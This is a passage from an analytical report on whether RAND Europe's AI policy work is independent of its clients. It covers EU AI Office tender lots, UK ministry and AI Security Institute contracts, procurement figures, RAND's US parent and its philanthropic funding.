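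The winners of two lots have announced their selection. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the first, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks and works on AI governance. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, is a subcontractor, as are Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on the fourth lot.

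Technopolis, a research and consulting firm, is doing the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. It had already helped the AI Office prepare its first code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The firm's new contract runs to the end of 2028.

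Neither announcement mentions RAND Europe, though that does not show that it lost a bid. It is unclear who leads the other four lots, and whether RAND Europe won, joined or bid for any of them. Those four include the lots on cyberattacks and loss of control, which best fit RAND Europe's recent work, including the crisis games about criminals using AI for cyberattacks.

The tender shows that the AI Office could fill at least two lots without RAND Europe among the partners the winners named. This only partly supports the sceptical view, because much of the work is building and running tests of AI models, and a policy institute might not want that work or be the natural choice for it.

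### RAND Europe and its peers

RAND Europe's competitors vary with the type of work. It competes with Technopolis, Deloitte and similar firms for studies commissioned by EU bodies. Its work on the risks of advanced models overlaps with that of FAR.AI, SaferAI and GovAI. When it publishes its own proposals, it competes for officials' attention with Brussels policy institutes such as the Centre for Future Generations, the European Policy Centre and the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

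| | Known funding for EU AI work | Main output | Access to EU policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe | Contracts with Frontex and the Commission; some work names no client | Commissioned studies, policy reports, crisis games | Through clients, consultations and games with national officials |
| Technopolis | AI Office contract | Risk models, tests and compliance tools | Under contract, until the end of 2028 |
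| FAR.AI, SaferAI, GovAI | Shares of an AI Office contract | Threat models and tests of AI models | Under contract; FAR.AI leads and GovAI is a subcontractor |
| Centre for Future Generations, European Policy Centre, CERRE | Not established | Policy papers and events | Through publications, events and consultations |

RAND Europe fills more of these roles than the other institutes do, and it can use what it learns in one role in another. This advantage does not make it hard to replace in any single role, and it may be smaller than it looks because the institutes work together. The Centre for Future Generations, which competes with RAND Europe for attention in Brussels, was its partner on the AGI study.

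The sceptical view is weakest for that study, because nobody commissioned it. An agency that wants a report on border AI will get one from some supplier, but nobody had asked for a study of Europe's readiness for AGI or for the AGI Preparedness Report it proposed. If RAND Europe and its partner had not chosen the question, there might have been no such proposal, or it might have come later and in a different form. If the Commission President did order the report, RAND Europe would have a stronger claim to have changed EU policy than it has from any of its work for Frontex.

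## The dispute over commissioned research and independence

Frontex asked RAND Europe how border guards could use AI and left out whether they should. That omission shaped the report without anyone falsifying anything. The broader case against relying on commissioned research goes like this:

1. The client sets or agrees the question, which rules out some answers from the start.
2. The client comments on drafts and may be able to prevent publication.
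3. The same client will help decide who gets the next contract.
4. Researchers know this, so they tend to choose the milder of two defensible wordings and to drop proposals that the client would dislike.
5. Institutes that behave this way win more work. Over time, published research tilts towards what clients want, even if every sentence in it is true.

The argument's weakest part is its claim about how researchers behave, which is plausible but cannot be tested without the private drafts that clients saw.

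RAND Europe also has a commercial reason to protect its reputation for independence, because a ministry that wants outside support for a decision gains little from an institute known for flattery. But outsiders never see the criticism that a researcher cuts from a draft, so those cuts don't damage its reputation.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify some of RAND's safeguards (disclosure of funders, quality review, conflict screening and open publication) much more easily than others.

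Disclosure of funders is the easiest to check, because it appears in the published work. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study of military AI, names both its clients, the MOD and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), in the preface. It also thanks five officials by name for sponsoring the research and giving feedback on it.

RAND publishes its research standards, and some of its reports name their reviewers, but the reviewers' comments are private. The *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022, require researchers to avoid conflicts of interest and remain independent. Researchers must also report their sources of support, assumptions and limitations "to the greatest extent feasible". The military AI study was reviewed by Erik Silfversten and Luke Huxtable,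 who had led the Frontex study and were RAND colleagues of the authors. They were well placed to find errors but less well placed to resist pressure from a client, since their employer had the same interest in future contracts as the authors did.

Conflict screening is even harder to verify. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, a procedure for US health studies, requires all staff to take training and report their interests. Such rules are suited to conflicts such as a researcher owning shares in a company under study, but they do much less about an institute's own wish to keep a good customer. RAND also screens projects, but outsiders cannot see whether it has ever turned one down because of who was paying.

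RAND Europe's research ethics committee has an external chair and up to nine members of staff, and RAND Europe gives it the power to halt a study. Its job is to protect the people researchers interview or survey, for instance by making sure that they consent, and it does not protect findings from clients' influence.

Public procurement records offer a partial check on whether RAND Europe's commissioned studies are published. British public bodies publish notices of many of the contracts they award, so anyone could list RAND Europe's contracts and look for a report from each. No one appears to have done this for its AI work. The check would miss classified studies, subcontracts and work for private clients.

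### Income and public contracts

The Cambridge company had a turnover of £18.6 million in the year to September 2025, when it had 189 employees, according to accounts filed at Companies House. Its turnover was £16.3 million the year before and £13.6 million the year before that. These totals are not broken down by client, so it is unclear how much came from the UK government, EU bodies, RAND in the US, foundations and companies. It is also unclear how much came from AI work.

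The EU Transparency Register does not easily fill the gap. According to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database built on the register, non-commercial organisations report their whole budget there, and lobbying is only a small part of it. A large budget for RAND Europe's Brussels association would not show that it lobbied heavily or that EU bodies had supplied the money. The amount EU bodies pay RAND Europe is not established either.

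A database that matches public contracts to companies' Companies House entries lists 82 UK public contracts for RAND Europe, worth £121.2 million in total. That would be more than six years of turnover at the 2025 rate. Seven entries from 2016 account for £91 million of the total, an average of £13 million each, while the eleven entries for 2025 average about £218,000.

The 2016 entries are probably framework agreements. In a framework, a public body approves a group of suppliers and states the most it expects to spend through all of them, often over several years. It then places separate orders, known as call-offs, with individual suppliers. A supplier on a £20 million framework may win £200,000 of orders or none, but its entry in a database can still be listed at the full £20 million. The database also includes call-offs, such as five that the funding body UK Research and Innovation awarded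 in May 2025, worth between £49,650 and £135,600 each. Adding frameworks and call-offs together can count the same money twice. The database also labels the total "political finance", although these are purchases of research, not donations.

Without 2016, the total falls to about £30 million. From 2022 to 2025 the listed awards average roughly £6 million a year, which is between a third and a half of the company's annual turnover in the three years with known figures. This comparison is very rough because the later entries may also include ceilings and some contracts are surely missing. It suggests that British public bodies together are a major source of income for RAND Europe, and that offending all of them would be expensive, though offending one might not be.

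### A study for the ministry it had criticised

The MOD is the best test of the dependence argument because RAND Europe publicly criticised the MOD and worked for it within a few months. RAND Europe sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry into the MOD's use of AI on 17 January 2024, and Black testified on 20 February. In March, the FCDO and the MOD's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which makes the department's AI policy, jointly commissioned a RAND Europe study led by Black.

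The committee knew in general terms that the MOD was a client. In the written evidence, Jouan and colleagues described RAND's work for "governments, militaries, and non-governmental organisations" but named none of them. When Black testified, he told MPs that he drew on research RAND had done for the MOD. The contract did not yet exist, so he could not have disclosed it. It is not established whether talks about it had begun by then, or whether RAND Europe told the committee about it later.

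Jouan and colleagues openly criticised the MOD in their evidence, calling its procurement risk-averse and its priorities hard to assess. If RAND Europe was softening its views to win work, it did so only to a limited extent. The contract also shows that public criticism did not stop the MOD from hiring it. However, much of this criticism carried little risk for a supplier because official scrutineers had already published it. Jouan and colleagues cited the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, on the MOD's shortage of digital skills, and the Defence Committee on several faults in procurement.

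The dates do not show a motive on either side. The MOD might have chosen RAND Europe because of the evidence, despite it, or without having read it.

The study took only a month. According to RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a summary of the project, the researchers reviewed about 200 sources from a longlist of 1,500 and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts. They also drew on two parliamentary inquiries then under way, one of which was probably the Commons inquiry. They used this material to build a framework for thinking about how military AI might change relations between states.

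The framework separates a country's *potential* for advantage, which comes from resources such as its economy and military equipment, from its *propensity* for advantage, its ability to turn those resources into results. AI can affect both. A country might have excellent AI companies and still gain little if its armed forces are slow to adopt what they make. Black and colleagues then compared the effects across superpowers, middle powers such as the UK, small states and armed groups, and across situations from peacetime rivalry to nuclear war.

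Black and colleagues listed ten priority issues, including deepfakes that mislead commanders in a crisis, AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, changes in the balance between attack and defence that could weaken nuclear deterrence, and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. They stressed their "deep uncertainty" about all of this and said the ranking should change as evidence improves.

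Some of the conclusions suited the MOD. The researchers complained that debate concentrates on risks at the expense of opportunities, and the first action they proposed was to speed up investment in military AI, which the MOD's own 2022 strategy already aimed to do. Other conclusions were less welcome to the ministry, so the researchers did not tell it only what it wanted to hear. They called the risks "underappreciated", proposed confidence-building measures with China, and wanted shared norms to lead eventually to "more robust binding agreements". The clients had asked about opportunities as well as risks, which may explain the more welcome conclusions better than any pressure on the researchers does.

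The clients were closely involved throughout the study. The researchers refined their framework with the MOD and the FCDO, and officials gave feedback. The government published *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) on 8 October, a month after RAND did, under the heading "Independent report". That description is fair if it means that outsiders wrote the report and took responsibility for its errors, but too generous if readers take it to mean that officials had no part in the work. To RAND Europe's credit, both its report and its project summary disclose the officials' involvement.

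RAND Europe also had an unusually concrete incentive to please its client here. The study was a first look at the subject, and Black and colleagues wrote that follow-on work would inform the UK's strategy for international engagement on military AI, without saying who would do it. RAND Europe has since taken on linked studies for the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme, including the one on adversarial attacks, but it is not established that these are the follow-on work. Even if they are, a client may rehire a supplier simply because the first study was good.

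### The AI Security Institute and a forum in Brussels

RAND Europe also works for AISI, its partner in the crisis games. On 19 December 2025, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), awarded RAND Europe a £348,959 contract that ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026. According to the award notice from DSIT (2026), AISI wanted methods for identifying and monitoring the risks that arise as operators build advanced AI into critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, so that government departments and regulators could prepare for them.

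DSIT bought the work through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers that new firms can join. The notice allows for either a small competition among the listed suppliers or a direct purchase, so it does not show whether RAND Europe faced competition.

It is also unclear whether DSIT or RAND Europe has published the results. If they have been kept secret, the reason may be security rather than interference, since a method for finding weak points in the electricity grid could help an attacker. But the public could not judge the work, and RAND Europe could not use it to show that its advice to AISI is frank.

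The contract is worth just under 2 per cent of the company's turnover in the previous financial year, so losing it would hardly have threatened RAND Europe. It may matter more to the team that did the work. AISI is a small part of government with an outsized role in AI policy, so anyone who studies how the UK handles advanced AI will eventually have to assess it, and RAND Europe would be assessing a client and partner. No known document shows that it has softened a judgement of AISI for this reason.

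DSIT has also paid RAND Europe to host a forum in Brussels on the security and growth of frontier technology. The contract notice, DSIT's *Economic Security Forum [Brussels]* (2025), records a £45,000 contract, excluding VAT, that the department signed on 19 November 2025 after an open competition. RAND Europe was to invite European governments, EU institutions, industry and academics. One purpose was to find areas where the UK and the EU could cooperate more closely.

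The concern is that a non-EU government was paying RAND Europe to bring EU officials together, while RAND Europe also advises the European Commission on AI in its own name. The sum is small, and there were no research findings to distort. The arrangement is harmless if the officials know who is paying. The notice is public, but it is not established whether the invitations named DSIT.

Companies can buy something similar through the RAND Europe Partners Network. Members can sponsor a public event and are invited to annual receptions and dinners where they can meet policymakers. RAND Europe promises to name members prominently on its website, so outsiders can see who they are, but it would be harder to find out whether a dinner had changed a research agenda.

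### The American parent

RAND, which owns RAND Europe, does a great deal of work for the US government. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of US federal contractors, puts RAND's federal contract revenue at $262.9 million, including $171 million for defence. RAND's total revenue is $469.7 million by its own account, so the federal government probably provides more than half of it. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, a page on its national security division, three of RAND's four federally funded research centres work for the US Air Force, the US Army and the Department of Homeland Security. The fourth works for the Secretary of War's office, the Joint Staff and defence intelligence agencies, among others.

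European governments are debating how far they should depend on US technology, and some may hesitate to take advice on it from an institute with a US parent. RAND Europe has close ties to RAND. Andrew Hoehn, who leads research at RAND, became a director of RAND Europe in December 2023, and RAND's finance chief is also an officer of the company. Its directors also include Cambridge academics.

The company has also needed its parent's money. Figures at Companies House imply that in September 2023 it owed about £3.1 million more than it owned. The following month it issued new shares for £6.3 million, presumably to RAND, its only shareholder. Without that money, its debts would still have exceeded its assets two years later. RAND Europe can probably withstand the loss of any single British contract, but it might have failed if its parent had refused to support it.

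None of this shows that RAND or a US agency has influenced what RAND Europe writes about AI, and no known document does. RAND Europe's published work gives some evidence against such influence. Jouan and colleagues warned MPs that the US technology sector could absorb the UK's. Negele and colleagues said that Europe has limited leverage in the AI value chain and argued for a European strategy. An institute protecting American interests would have little reason to draw attention to either problem.

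### Philanthropic money

Donors concerned about AI have also given RAND large sums. The main one is Open Philanthropy, a US funder started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and is very concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records a further $2.5 million.

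This funding drew criticism in the US press in December 2023. Some RAND employees feared that RAND was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an article in Politico's DFD newsletter. Politico had also reported that RAND staff helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND replied, in essence, that its job is to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

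Gifts of this kind differ from commissioned research because Open Philanthropy did not set each question. It let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money, and he put the spring 2023 and 2024 gifts into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. But Open Philanthropy chose an organisation whose president already shared some of its concerns, and it could decide whether to give again, so the argument about future contracts applies to donors too.

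No known document links these gifts to RAND Europe. The most likely place for a link is the AGI study, which had no apparent client and deals with a subject that such donors care about. Its funder has not been established. Concern about AGI is not in itself a sign of a donor's influence, since Black and colleagues listed AGI among their priority risks in a study that two British ministries had paid for. They also complained in that study that AGI takes up too much of the debate about military AI, which an organisation serving effective altruism would be unlikely to publish.
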